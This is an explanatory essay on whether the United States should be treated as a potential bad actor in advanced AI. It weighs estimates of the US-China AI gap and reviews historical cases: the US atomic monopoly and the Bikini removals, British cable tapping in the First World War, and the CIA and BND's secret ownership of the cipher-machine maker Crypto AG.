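# Whether the United States should be treated as a potential bad actor in advanced AI, and how governments have abused a technological lead

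## What it means to call a state a bad actor

In risk analysis, a bad actor is a party that analysts expect to use a technology to harm or coerce others if it can. Writers on artificial intelligence usually give this role to criminals and rival governments, especially China, and mostly present the United States as the country that has to stay ahead of them. *China Derangement Syndrome*, a forum essay, collects statements of this view. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, contrasted AI led by the United States and its allies, which he said would spread the benefits, with authoritarian AI, and the investor Marc Andreessen wrote of a "much darker Chinese vision". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible".

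*Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a forum post by a citizen of neither China nor the United States, asks whether anyone has written down a justification for assuming that the government of the country leading in advanced AI will use its lead well. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The economist Tyler Cowen warned in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* that the government with the most powerful systems might itself become the bad actor. The assumption that it will use its lead well may well be right. *China won't win the AI race* (2026), another forum post, describes the assumption as accepted wisdom in the West, though its author admits to having seen no survey.

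### The terms

Whether a state is a bad actor depends on what it is able, inclined and free to do. Its ability comes from technology and money, and its inclination from its leaders and what they fear. It is free to act when nobody at home or abroad can stop it. The usual case for trusting the United States is that its intentions are reasonably good, and that courts and voters limit its freedom to act when they are not. A technological lead increases a state's ability and also its freedom, since rivals who cannot match a capability find it harder to deter its use.

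A commenter under *China won't win the AI race* warned against confusing the American state with the regime that runs it, because regimes there change often. Agencies, data centres and statutes outlast a president, so a judgment about how the United States will use AI in ten years cannot rest on anyone's opinion of the current president. The post's author replied that American foreign policy changes less between administrations than the commenter suggested.

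The home government is the government of the country where the analyst or AI company is based. For most leading AI companies, that is the US government.

A technological lead is a capability that a state's rivals or targets cannot match or escape for some time. The lead can last much longer over a target than over a rival. A rival government may catch up within months, but a woman whose own government reads her messages has no laboratory that could help her catch up, so for her the lead lasts until some institution ends it.

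Abuse is the hardest of these terms to define. It covers any use of a technological lead that breaks the state's own law or international human rights law, or that coerces people or states who have no way to contest it. Lawbreaking alone would be too narrow a test, because a government that writes its own surveillance statute can make a great deal of surveillance legal. Coercion may be too broad a test, because states coerce one another constantly and most people think some of it is right, such as sanctions against an invader. The best one can do is say which test each case meets, so that a reader who counts only lawbreaking can disregard the other cases.

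A liberal democracy is a state with contested elections in which courts, a legislature and individual rights also limit the executive. Checks are the bodies and rules that can expose or stop a government's abuses, such as courts, legislatures, the press, inspectors and elections. Some checks can do one without the other. A newspaper can expose a programme but has no power to end it, and a court that sits in secret can end one without the public hearing of it. Checks also tend to protect citizens best. A foreigner whose messages pass through an American server has no vote in American elections, so an American legislator risks little by ignoring him. A state can therefore be a liberal democracy at home while facing weaker checks on how it treats people abroad.

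### Three questions that people run together

Asking whether the United States is a bad actor can mean asking whether it is worse than its rivals, whether it is dangerous in itself, or whether precautions against misuse should cover it as they cover others. It is easy to answer the first question when someone has asked the third. China's government might well do worse things with a lead in AI, but that doesn't answer someone who wants American agencies to get a warrant before they search a database.

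The answer to the third question can be yes even if the answer to the first is no, just as a bank can audit all its branches without accusing any one manager. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the home government has a 5 percent chance of seriously misusing a lead and the rival has a 20 percent chance, and that the harm would be equally bad in either case. A safeguard that halves the risk at home lowers it to 2.5 percent, whatever the rival's risk is.

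The rival's 20 percent risk matters only if the safeguard makes the rival more likely to take the lead. Suppose the home state is sure to stay ahead without the safeguard, and let *x* be the chance that it loses the lead with the safeguard. The risk with the safeguard is then 2.5(1 − *x*) + 20*x* percent, compared with 5 percent without it, and the two are equal when *x* is one in seven. So even someone who thinks the rival is four times as dangerous as the home state should want this safeguard, unless it adds more than about 14 percentage points to the chance of losing the lead.

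The size of *x* depends on the kind of precaution. It is presumably close to zero for a rule that officials must log their searches. It could be large for a unilateral halt to training frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), in which case the comparison with China matters.

People disagree about how much of its AI lead the United States would lose by slowing down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the loss would be smaller than many people think. Chinese companies gain several months by following close behind American ones, partly through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. If American companies held their models back, Chinese companies would have less to learn from. ChinaTalk concedes that the evidence for its estimate is scarce, but the estimate does suggest that people who expect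 a large loss should argue that it would happen and not just assume it.

When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody seemed to have a clear answer. She concluded from the policies on offer that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". If precautions at home must wait until the lead is large enough, a government that always wants a larger lead will never take them.

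### The American position in late 2026

The United States leads in AI by most measures, but analysts disagree about how far ahead it is. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI reports that American developers have built every model at the frontier of that index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

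Other estimates are similar. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire called Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably the most capable Chinese model and cited a joint American and British government assessment that put it closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, put the gap at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). ChinaTalk would add about two months to Epoch's figure, because Epoch dates models by public release and American companies often keep their best models in-house for months before releasing them. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag might reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

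The *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, gives a quite different picture. It reports that the performance gap between the US and China has "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent in October and called it the lowest on record, though China Daily is a state newspaper with an obvious interest in reporting a small gap.

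Part of this disagreement is about units, because a small percentage and a lag of several months can describe the same gap. Epoch AI also compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, and finds that the open models have been eight points behind on average since January 2026. On an index where GPT-5 scores 150, eight points is about 5 percent, which Epoch equates to a lag of four months.

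Stanford reports that the lead has changed hands several times since early 2025, whereas Epoch reports that the United States has held it throughout. They cannot both be right if they are measuring the same thing. Based on the four-month figure, the Chinese lag in 2026 may also be shorter than the long-run average, at least if the best open models have mostly been Chinese, as Kimi K3 is. It seems safest to say that Chinese models are some months behind, probably four to nine.

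The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top American labs have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad.

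Private investment follows the same pattern. Investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, according to Stanford figures reported by MeriTalk, while *China won’t win the AI race* gives $12.4 billion for China. But the American position depends on a foreign company, since one Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the chips in AI data centres, according to Stanford HAI.

The American lead belongs primarily to companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The American government can use that lead only to the extent that it can buy access or order or persuade the companies to cooperate. The seven-month figure measures the lead over the nearest rival. Epoch puts the United States and China far ahead of every other country, so the American lead over most governments, and over nearly all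 private individuals, is much longer than seven months.

### Five questions for every case

Eight cases provide evidence about how dangerous a government with a technological lead can be. Five are mainly American: the atomic monopoly after 1945; surveillance at home; control of payments, cloud services and chips; AI in immigration enforcement; and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The other three are the reading of foreign messages through British telegraph cables and the cipher-machine maker Crypto AG, predictive policing in Xinjiang, and Israel's surveillance and targeting of Palestinians. The same five questions apply to each case.

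1. What was the lead? The answer has to name something that the state could do and others could not. Otherwise any misconduct by a rich country would pass for evidence about technology.
2. Whom did the state use it on, and could they vote? If the targets were mostly people without a vote, then elections offered them little protection, however free the elections were.
3. Was the use lawful at the time? Legislatures sometimes forbid a practice after it comes to light, and sometimes authorise it, so the law of a later date is a poor guide.
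4. How did it become known? A court case, a parliamentary inquiry, a leak and a foreign defector each reveal something different about whether the checks were working.
5. What ended or limited it? It may have been a domestic check, a rival who caught up, a company's refusal, or nothing so far. If it was usually the rival, a policy of making the lead as large as possible weakens the very thing that used to end the abuse.

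### Why a count of cases cannot rank states

Five of the eight cases are American, but that says nothing about where the United States ranks, because people who collect such cases look for places where a government had a lead and something notable happened. A complete list of known abuses would also be misleading.

Open societies expose a larger share of their own abuses. Suppose one state commits ten abuses and its reporters, courts and legislators expose six, while another commits forty and only four become known. The first state looks worse on the known record, though it has committed a quarter as many abuses. The figures can't be scaled up to correct for this, because nobody knows what share of abuses stays hidden.

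A commenter under *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* applied the point to AI, arguing that censorship and state control of the media would make the world less likely to learn of reckless decisions or early warning signs in China. Another objected that the top AI labs publish little wherever they are, and would grant only that they are "equally opaque". The objection has some force for what happens inside companies, but less for what governments do with the finished systems, because American litigants and reporters have ways to investigate this that their Chinese counterparts mostly lack.

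Restraint leaves fewer records than abuse. An agency that reads a million telegrams leaves telegrams and invoices, and may prompt a committee of inquiry, while an official who considers the same idea and drops it may leave only a memo or nothing. Estimating how often states abuse a lead would require counting the times they could have done so but held back, and no such count exists. Leaving out those times is unfair to every state among the cases, and probably most unfair to those that held a lead longest, since they had the most chances to refrain.

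A government can also keep a programme secret for decades, even in a democracy, so a recent record with no known abuses may reflect good conduct or only files that are still closed. How each known case came to light helps a little in judging which. If routine oversight found the abuse, it has probably found a fair share of the others, but if the abuse came out through a leak or a defector, its discovery was a matter of luck and more abuses are likely still hidden.

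## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from its first test, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. The United States never attacked the Soviet Union in that time, so these years have become the usual example of a democracy holding a decisive lead safely.

The example of American restraint leaves out the first four weeks after the test, when the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki and killed well over 100,000 people, most of them civilians. Historians still dispute whether it had good reason to drop them and whether the law of war allowed it. The restraint began the day after Nagasaki, when President Harry Truman ordered the military to drop no more atomic bombs.

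### A small and secret arsenal

The American lead was smaller than the word "monopoly" suggests. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official count, which starts at two weapons in 1945. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a standard collection of American historical statistics, gives higher figures.

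| Year | U.S. Department of Energy | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The two series probably count the same warheads at different times of year. *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, by Norris, Cochran and Arkin, lists 13 warheads at the end of June 1947, which matches the official figure. If the higher series gives December totals, the combined figures rise steadily, from 50 in mid-1948 to 110 that December and 170 in mid-1949.

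Many of these weapons were not ready for use. In April 1947 the stockpile probably held parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. In September 1945 the air force had asked for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2012), and attached a map showing how far into the Soviet Union American atomic attacks could reach. By either stockpile count, the United States did not have more than 123 bombs until 1949, the year its monopoly ended.

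Very few people knew how many atomic bombs the United States had. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) reproduces part of a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the bombs under civilian control. He asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, and complained that only the Atomic Energy Commissioners, senior officers and a few others could answer. The government kept the 1949 total classified until the 1990s. Most members of Congress did not know the size of the arsenal they were funding, so Congress was poorly placed to limit what the president did with it.

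### What the United States did with its lead

The American government's offer to give up the monopoly is the best evidence of its good intentions. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, its negotiator at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would control the plants, materials and processes needed to make atomic weapons worldwide. Baruch took most of the design from an earlier American report and added punishments that no country could veto in the Security Council. The authority would take control in stages, and the United States would keep its bombs until it judged the controls adequate.

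Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, and only then discuss how to check that everyone had complied. Each government was asking the other to take the risk first. The American plan would have put Soviet atomic work under outside control while the United States was still armed, and the Soviet plan would have had the United States scrap its bombs with no way of knowing whether Stalin was building some.

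The U.S. Department of Energy's history *Negotiating International Control* calls what followed a debate in name only. The United States was demobilising its army while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and American officials would not give up the bomb without controls they trusted. In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission voted ten to none to approve a report containing Baruch's terms, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then stopped the plan.

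Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, denounced the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. He had a point about the plan's staging, and American tactics did not help. Time's *The Inflexibles* complained that Baruch treated the slightest change to his plan as a sacrilege. But a more flexible negotiator would probably have failed too. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's own files, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb. The offer shows that the American government was willing to share control on terms that kept the United States safe throughout. That counts in its favour, though it falls some way short of a willingness to disarm.

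Britain fared badly, although it was an ally and its scientists had helped to build the bomb. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed to keep working together after the war, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, often called the McMahon Act, cut Britain off from the joint work. Most of the legislators who voted for the act had never heard of the agreement. Britain then took what Wilson (2014), in *Churchill's Bomb*, calls "its own lonely road to the bomb" and tested one in 1952. Under another wartime agreement, neither country could use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Britain gave up its veto, one of the few outside checks on American use of the bomb, in January 1948 as part of a bargain over uranium and technical information.

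The United States came closest to making a nuclear threat during the Soviet blockade of Berlin. In July 1948 it sent about 60 B-29 bombers to Britain and made sure the newspapers knew. B-29s had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, so the deployment clearly hinted at a nuclear attack, but these aircraft could not carry atomic weapons and the bombs stayed in America. The bombers may have discouraged Soviet attacks on the Western airlift that kept the city supplied, but they did not get the roads reopened, and the blockade lasted another ten months.

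Pacific islanders suffered most directly from the monopoly after 1945. In February 1946 the American military governor of the Marshall Islands, which the United States occupied, asked the 167 inhabitants of Bikini Atoll to leave temporarily so that the navy could test atomic bombs there. The United States had already chosen the site. The islanders went to Rongerik, a smaller atoll that could not feed them, and were close to starving by early 1948, when the Americans moved them again. The tests continued until 1958 and left Bikini too contaminated for a safe return. In 2001 a tribunal set up under a later agreement between the United States and the Marshall Islands awarded the Bikinians more than $560 million, but it had far too little money to pay, and American courts declined to enforce the award.

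The islanders had no vote in American elections. It is less clear whether their removal was lawful. In July 1947 the United States became trustee of the islands under an agreement with the UN that obliged it to protect the inhabitants against the loss of their land, but also let it close areas for security reasons. The Bikinians had left more than a year before the agreement took effect. The people of Enewetak, another atoll in the Marshalls, left in December 1947, when it was already in force. Lawful or not, both removals were abuse in the sense that they coerced people who had no way to contest them. Neither removal was secret. The navy invited reporters to watch the first Bikini tests, but the publicity did not help the islanders return home.

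### The proposals for preventive war

Some Americans and their allies wanted to use the monopoly to make it permanent. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. In 1947 a board that evaluated the Bikini tests for the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended that Congress redefine aggression so that a president could strike first at a country preparing an atomic attack. Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador in April 1948 that the West should threaten to raze Soviet cities unless the Soviet Union withdrew from Berlin and eastern Germany. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the threat of war might force Stalin to accept international control.

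Quester (2000), in *Nuclear Monopoly*, asks what deterred the United States while the Soviet Union had no bomb with which to retaliate. Quester takes seriously the argument for preventive war, which is that an early war with a few crude bombs might have prevented a later one in which both sides used hydrogen bombs. The argument depends on the later war being likely, and that war has not happened. An attack in 1948 would therefore have killed a great many people to prevent something that, as far as anyone can tell, was not going to occur, although nobody could have been sure of that at the time.

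Truman's government never adopted preventive war as a policy. In August 1950, after the monopoly had ended, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel cooperation for peace. The White House disowned the speech, and a week later Truman said on the radio that preventive war was a weapon of dictators and not of free countries.

### Why Truman held back

One explanation is moral and political. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025) describes Truman as hating the bomb. In July 1948, with Berlin under blockade, the defence secretary asked him to transfer the whole stockpile from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to the military. Truman answered that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it killed women, children and unarmed people. Two days later he told his cabinet that he had refused, although the Joint Chiefs and the heads of all three services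 supported the transfer and war seemed possible at any moment.

Much of this account comes from the diary of David Lilienthal, who headed the commission and was arguing against the transfer, so he had reason to record whatever supported his side. But Truman's decision is known from more than the diary, and it fits the rest of his conduct. The extent of Truman's reluctance is less clear. In September 1948 he tacitly approved a policy paper that left the decision to use atomic weapons to the president alone, and he told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to make that decision but would if necessary.

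The other explanation is that a first strike would not have worked. In mid-1948 the United States had about 50 bombs and only some 30 aircraft able to carry them. It could have wrecked a number of Soviet cities but could not have stopped the Soviet army from marching west. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities and concluded that the attack would not by itself force a surrender or seriously slow a Soviet advance into Western Europe. American intelligence also expected the Soviet bomb around 1953, so officials thought they had several more years to decide.

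The years after 1949 help to separate these explanations. By the official count, the United States had 299 bombs in 1950 and 1,169 in 1953. The Soviet Union still had far fewer, yet the United States did not strike first, so a shortage of bombs cannot be the whole reason it held back. The Soviet army remained a good reason not to strike throughout, because more bombs did not make Western Europe much easier to hold.

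The practical obstacles were probably enough to rule out a preventive war before 1949, and Truman's scruples probably explain why he did so little even to threaten one. The case is therefore weaker evidence of American restraint than people usually suppose, since nobody knows what his government would have done if a strike had been easy and sure to succeed. The restraint that came from his scruples also depended on him personally. The law kept the bombs in civilian hands, but he could have ordered their transfer to the military, and neither Congress nor the courts had to approve their use.

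### Whether a monopoly helps to win by threats

A state can also exploit a lead without going to war, by threatening others until they give way. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) assumes that the bomb gave the United States "unparalleled international influence". The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann tested a narrower version of this claim in *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017). In the third chapter, *Standoffs*, they examine 210 occasions between 1918 and 2001 when one or more states demanded a change from another state and threatened force if it refused. They count a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

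Threats by nuclear-armed states succeeded 20 percent of the time, and threats by other states 32 percent. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16 percent. After allowing for the stakes, the balance of conventional forces and other factors, Sechser and Fuhrmann found no statistically significant difference between nuclear states and the rest. The data therefore show no sign that the bomb helps threats succeed, but they do not show that it makes them fail. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* (Perkovich 2017) summarises their reasoning that a nuclear attack is a poor way to seize land or change a government, and that it would turn much of the world against the attacker. The state making the demand also usually has less at stake than the state resisting it.

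These figures include every military threat that a nuclear-armed state made, whether or not anyone mentioned nuclear weapons. One of the ten successes was the American demand in 1994 that Haiti restore its elected president. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, count only ten truly nuclear threats since 1945, of which three plausibly succeeded. They also argue that success rates mislead because governments that would yield to nuclear pressure tend to avoid the crisis or concede early, so those that are threatened are mostly stubborn. Sechser and Fuhrmann tested for this kind of selection in their own data and found that it made little difference to their results. A reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* raised another version of the problem, that ambitious or endangered states are the most likely to build the bomb.

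Downes and Glaser count the threat to Japan in 1945 as one of three successes. They attribute it to surprise, since Japan had entered the war without knowing that such a weapon would exist. That advantage could not last, and the data offer little evidence about the rest of the monopoly. Sechser and Fuhrmann's list of failed threats by nuclear-armed states includes no American threat before 1964. Truman later suggested that he had forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946 by threatening to use the bomb, but Perkovich notes that he never made the threat.

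### Why surveillance may be different

From 1945 to 1949, the United States had few atomic bombs and faced a rival with a very large army. This case suggests that a government may gain little from a short lead in a weapon when using it would be conspicuous and have serious consequences for that government. The case is much weaker evidence about governments that can use their lead with few consequences, as those able to read other people's messages usually can.

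Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, call nuclear weapons neither useful tools of conquest nor low-cost tools of punishment. They do not discuss surveillance, which works differently. Once a state has access to a cable or a database, it can read each further message at almost no cost, and the writer usually never finds out. The state does not have to threaten anyone, so the credibility of its threats does not matter. Its officials may never face a decision as stark as Truman's, because a programme can grow one search at a time.

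The Soviet test ended the American atomic monopoly, but it did not return Bikini Atoll to the islanders whom the United States had moved to make way for its own tests. Similarly, when a rival catches up in surveillance, that does not help the people being watched.

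## British telegraph cables and Crypto AG as ways to read other countries' messages

A government can read foreign messages by controlling the lines that carry them or the machines that encrypt them. Britain tapped telegraph cables during the First World War, when much of the world's telegraph traffic crossed its territory. In 1970, the United States and West Germany secretly bought the Swiss company Crypto AG, through which they sabotaged encryption machines. Many of the messages came from neutral or friendly governments.

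### Britain and the cables

According to *Zimmerman Telegram* (Cox, 2016), British planners devised a plan in 1911 to cut Germany's ocean cables near the German coast, to force Germany to send messages by wireless or along routes that Britain could intercept. A cable ship carried out the plan in August 1914, in the first days of the war. The British cut five transatlantic cables and six between Britain and Germany, according to the National WWI Museum and Memorial's *Zimmermann Telegram*.

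Germany then had to borrow cables from neutral countries. The United States, still neutral, let German diplomats send coded messages over its diplomatic lines in return for a promise that the messages were routine. Neither government knew that Britain had been tapping the State Department's transatlantic cables since early in the war, as *The Secret History of the Zimmermann Telegram* recounts.

On 16 January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, used this arrangement to offer Mexico an alliance if the United States entered the war. Mexico would get back Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. The American ambassador in Berlin forwarded the telegram without knowing its contents, and it travelled through Copenhagen and London to the German embassy in Washington. Room 40, the codebreaking section of the British Admiralty, intercepted and deciphered it.

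The British wanted President Woodrow Wilson to see the telegram but could not tell him how they had got it, because Germany might change its codes and the Americans might suspect that Britain was also reading theirs. *The Zimmermann telegram and Room 40* (2017), by the Foreign Office's historians, explains that Britain instead gave Wilson a slightly different version, which the German embassy in Washington had sent to Mexico. Britain gave him this version on 24 February so that it would look like a leak in Mexico. Zimmermann soon admitted that the telegram was his, and the United States declared war on 6 April.

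Britain gave the American government information it badly needed, but it had obtained that information by tapping the diplomatic cables of the United States, then a neutral country, and it misled Washington about the source. Washington could not object because it did not know about the tap. British codebreakers kept working on American diplomatic codes after the First World War. In February 1942 Winston Churchill told Franklin Roosevelt that they had worked out a system used by American diplomats, and that he had ordered them to stop when the two countries became allies.

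### A Swiss company with secret owners

A country that does not control the cables can still protect its messages by encrypting them, but during the Cold War most governments had to buy cipher machines to do so. Many bought them from Crypto AG, a firm near Zug in Switzerland. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, had supplied cipher machines to the American army in the Second World War. In February 2020 the Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF revealed that the firm had belonged to the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service.

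*The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), the Post's account, is based mainly on an internal CIA history from 2004 and on recollections that German officials compiled in 2008. Both present the operation as its organisers saw it, so they probably give more space to its successes than to its harms. The documents seem to be genuine. The Swiss Parliament's intelligence oversight committee obtained the CIA history and reported no doubts about its authenticity, though it found errors in the passages on Switzerland (*Fall Crypto AG*, Swiss Parliament, 2020).

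The Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of Miller's article, traces the arrangement to a 1951 dinner in Washington. Hagelin agreed with an old friend, the American codebreaker William Friedman, to sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved. Others would get older and weaker models, and the Americans would pay him for the lost sales.

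Hagelin had so far only withheld good machines, but in 1967 Crypto began to sell sabotaged ones, starting with the electronic H-460. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency, had designed its inner workings. Hagelin was nearly 80 by the end of the decade, and the CIA worried about who would own the firm after him. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND agreed to buy it for about $5.75 million. A Liechtenstein law firm hid the new owners behind shell companies and shares that did not require the owners' names.

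Crypto sold equipment to more than 120 countries, according to Miller. Gizmodo reports at least 62, which may include only the countries named in the documents. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines because they were suspicious of the firm's ties to the West.

### How to weaken a cipher machine

A cipher machine of this kind uses a short secret setting, the key, to generate a long, random-looking stream of letters called the keystream. The sender's machine adds the keystream to the message letter by letter, counting A as 0 and Z as 25 and going back to A after Z. The recipient's machine, set to the same key, generates the same keystream and subtracts it to recover the message. An eavesdropper cannot do this without the keystream, so the message is safe as long as nobody can predict the keystream and no part of it is used twice.

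In the mid-1960s Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, saw that a well-designed circuit could appear to produce random letters endlessly while repeating itself often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. This invented example, in which the machine enciphers two messages with the same four letters of keystream, shows why a repeat is so damaging.

| | Letters | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Keystream, used twice | QDXB | 16, 3, 23, 1 |
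| First message | ARMS | 0, 17, 12, 18 |
| First message, enciphered | QUJT | 16, 20, 9, 19 |
| Second message | SHIP | 18, 7, 8, 15 |
| Second message, enciphered | IKFQ | 8, 10, 5, 16 |

The eavesdropper has only QUJT and IKFQ. She subtracts the second from the first and gets 8, 10, 4, 3. Both contained the same keystream, so it cancels out and leaves the difference between the two original messages. She guesses that the first message is ARMS. Subtracting 8, 10, 4, 3 from ARMS gives SHIP, a real word, which suggests she guessed correctly. With longer messages, a wrong guess almost always produces nonsense, and diplomatic telegrams are full of titles and set phrases that are easy to guess.

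A correct guess also reveals the keystream, since QUJT minus ARMS is QDXB. Someone who knows how the circuit works may be able to work out the key from a stretch of keystream, and then read everything else the sender enciphered with that key. Two of Crypto's engineers, Mengia Caflisch and Juerg Spoerndli, tested several of the firm's devices and concluded that 100 characters of a message and its enciphered version would be enough to break them.

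The rigged machines appeared to work normally because the sender's and recipient's machines shared the same flaw, so every message deciphered correctly. According to the German account, the weakened ciphers had to pass the usual statistical tests for randomness, and the weaknesses had to look like a technical or human error if anyone found them. The machines did not secretly transmit their keys, and the NSA still had to intercept the messages, but the weakened ciphers sometimes cut the time needed to break them from months to seconds. Crypto also made secure versions for friendly governments. When one of its engineers fixed the weakness in Syria's machines in 1977, apparently without permission, the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian diplomatic messages, and the firm dismissed him.

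Even a government laboratory could fail to prove the sabotage. In 1977 Crypto's former head of research told the Swiss federal police that the firm was deliberately putting flaws into machines for export. The Swiss army's signals office did not get a suitable machine until 1982, when it obtained one from a neighbouring country. A year later it reported that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the circuit did not match the manual.

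### What the two agencies learned

At times, including in the 1980s, about 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA deciphered came from Crypto machines. During the Camp David peace talks in 1978, the Americans read the Egyptian president's messages to Cairo. After Iranian militants took American embassy staff hostage in 1979, President Jimmy Carter often asked the NSA how Iran's leaders were reacting to his proposals. Bobby Ray Inman, the agency's director at the time, recalled that it could answer about 85 percent of his questions.

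In 1982 the United States passed intelligence from Argentina's messages to Britain during the Falklands War, though the CIA history gives no details of that intelligence. Argentina suspected its Crypto AG machines, so the company sent its scientific adviser, a mathematician working secretly for the CIA and BND. The adviser told the Argentines that the NSA had probably broken an old speech scrambler but that their main device was unbreakable, and they kept buying from Crypto.

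In April 1986 a bomb in a West Berlin discotheque killed two American soldiers and a Turkish woman. Ten days later President Ronald Reagan ordered air strikes on Libya and said he had irrefutable evidence of its guilt. He said Libya's embassy in East Berlin had received orders for the attack more than a week in advance and had reported its success to Tripoli the day after it. By giving these details, he made clear that the Americans could read Libyan messages.

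The messages helped to establish who was responsible for the Berlin bombing but did not prevent it. The case therefore supports a narrower claim than the one defenders of such programmes often make, that they give warning of attacks. Miller's account does not establish when the Americans deciphered the order. The Iranian and Egyptian examples are better evidence of the programme's value, since the intelligence was useful to people who were trying to free hostages or make peace.

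### Hans Bühler and the German exit

Iran also used Crypto machines, and Reagan's speech increased its suspicions. In 1992 it arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto salesman who did not know that the CIA owned his employer, and interrogated him for nine months. *Thailand among countries targeted in CIA-Crypto espionage* (Miller and Mueller, 2020) describes CIA officials as worried mainly about what he knew and might tell the Iranians. The BND secretly provided the $1 million Iran wanted for his release. The CIA refused to contribute, citing the American policy against paying ransoms.

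Crypto dismissed Bühler after he came home, and he took his suspicions to the press. The CIA then backed a plan for the firm to sue him and drag out the case until he was exhausted. Although he had been telling the truth, he settled, declared his accusations baseless, and agreed to pay 100,000 francs each time he spoke to the press about them. This was probably the clearest coercion in the affair, and it targeted a private citizen of a neutral country.

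The BND had long objected to how freely the Americans spied on NATO allies, including Italy, Spain, Greece and Turkey. One German official complained that for the Americans "in the world of intelligence there were no friends". After the Bühler affair the Germans feared outrage in Europe if their role became public, and in September 1993 they agreed to sell their half of Crypto AG to the CIA for $17 million.

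The CIA owned the company for 48 years, until 2018. By then strong encryption software was widely available and the firm had lost much of its business, so commercial decline probably did more to end the operation than any court or legislature.

### What the Swiss authorities knew

Swiss intelligence learned in autumn 1993 that foreign agencies owned Crypto and that the company was exporting weak machines. It kept the operation secret and collected technical details of the ciphers so that it could break them itself, which it later did with American consent. Other governments can therefore exploit a weakness that one government builds into a machine. According to the CIA history, as many as five or six countries may have been reading the traffic.

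In 1994 and 1995 the Swiss federal police investigated Bühler's claims and questioned him and 20 other people connected with Crypto, but could not establish who owned the firm. Swiss intelligence knew, but told the police it had no sign that foreign intelligence services were behind Crypto. The Swiss Parliament's committee asked about the investigation repeatedly in 1994 and held hearings on cryptology in 2007 and 2009, but nobody told it who owned the firm. No defence minister learned of the operation until August 2019, when journalists were already investigating it.

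The committee concluded in November 2020 that Swiss law had allowed the intelligence service to use the company jointly with the Americans to collect information about other countries. It also found that the service had been wrong not to inform ministers, and that Switzerland shared responsibility for what Crypto did. The investigation relied on files stored in a converted military facility. The committee called their survival a stroke of luck, because Swiss agencies had destroyed many other records.

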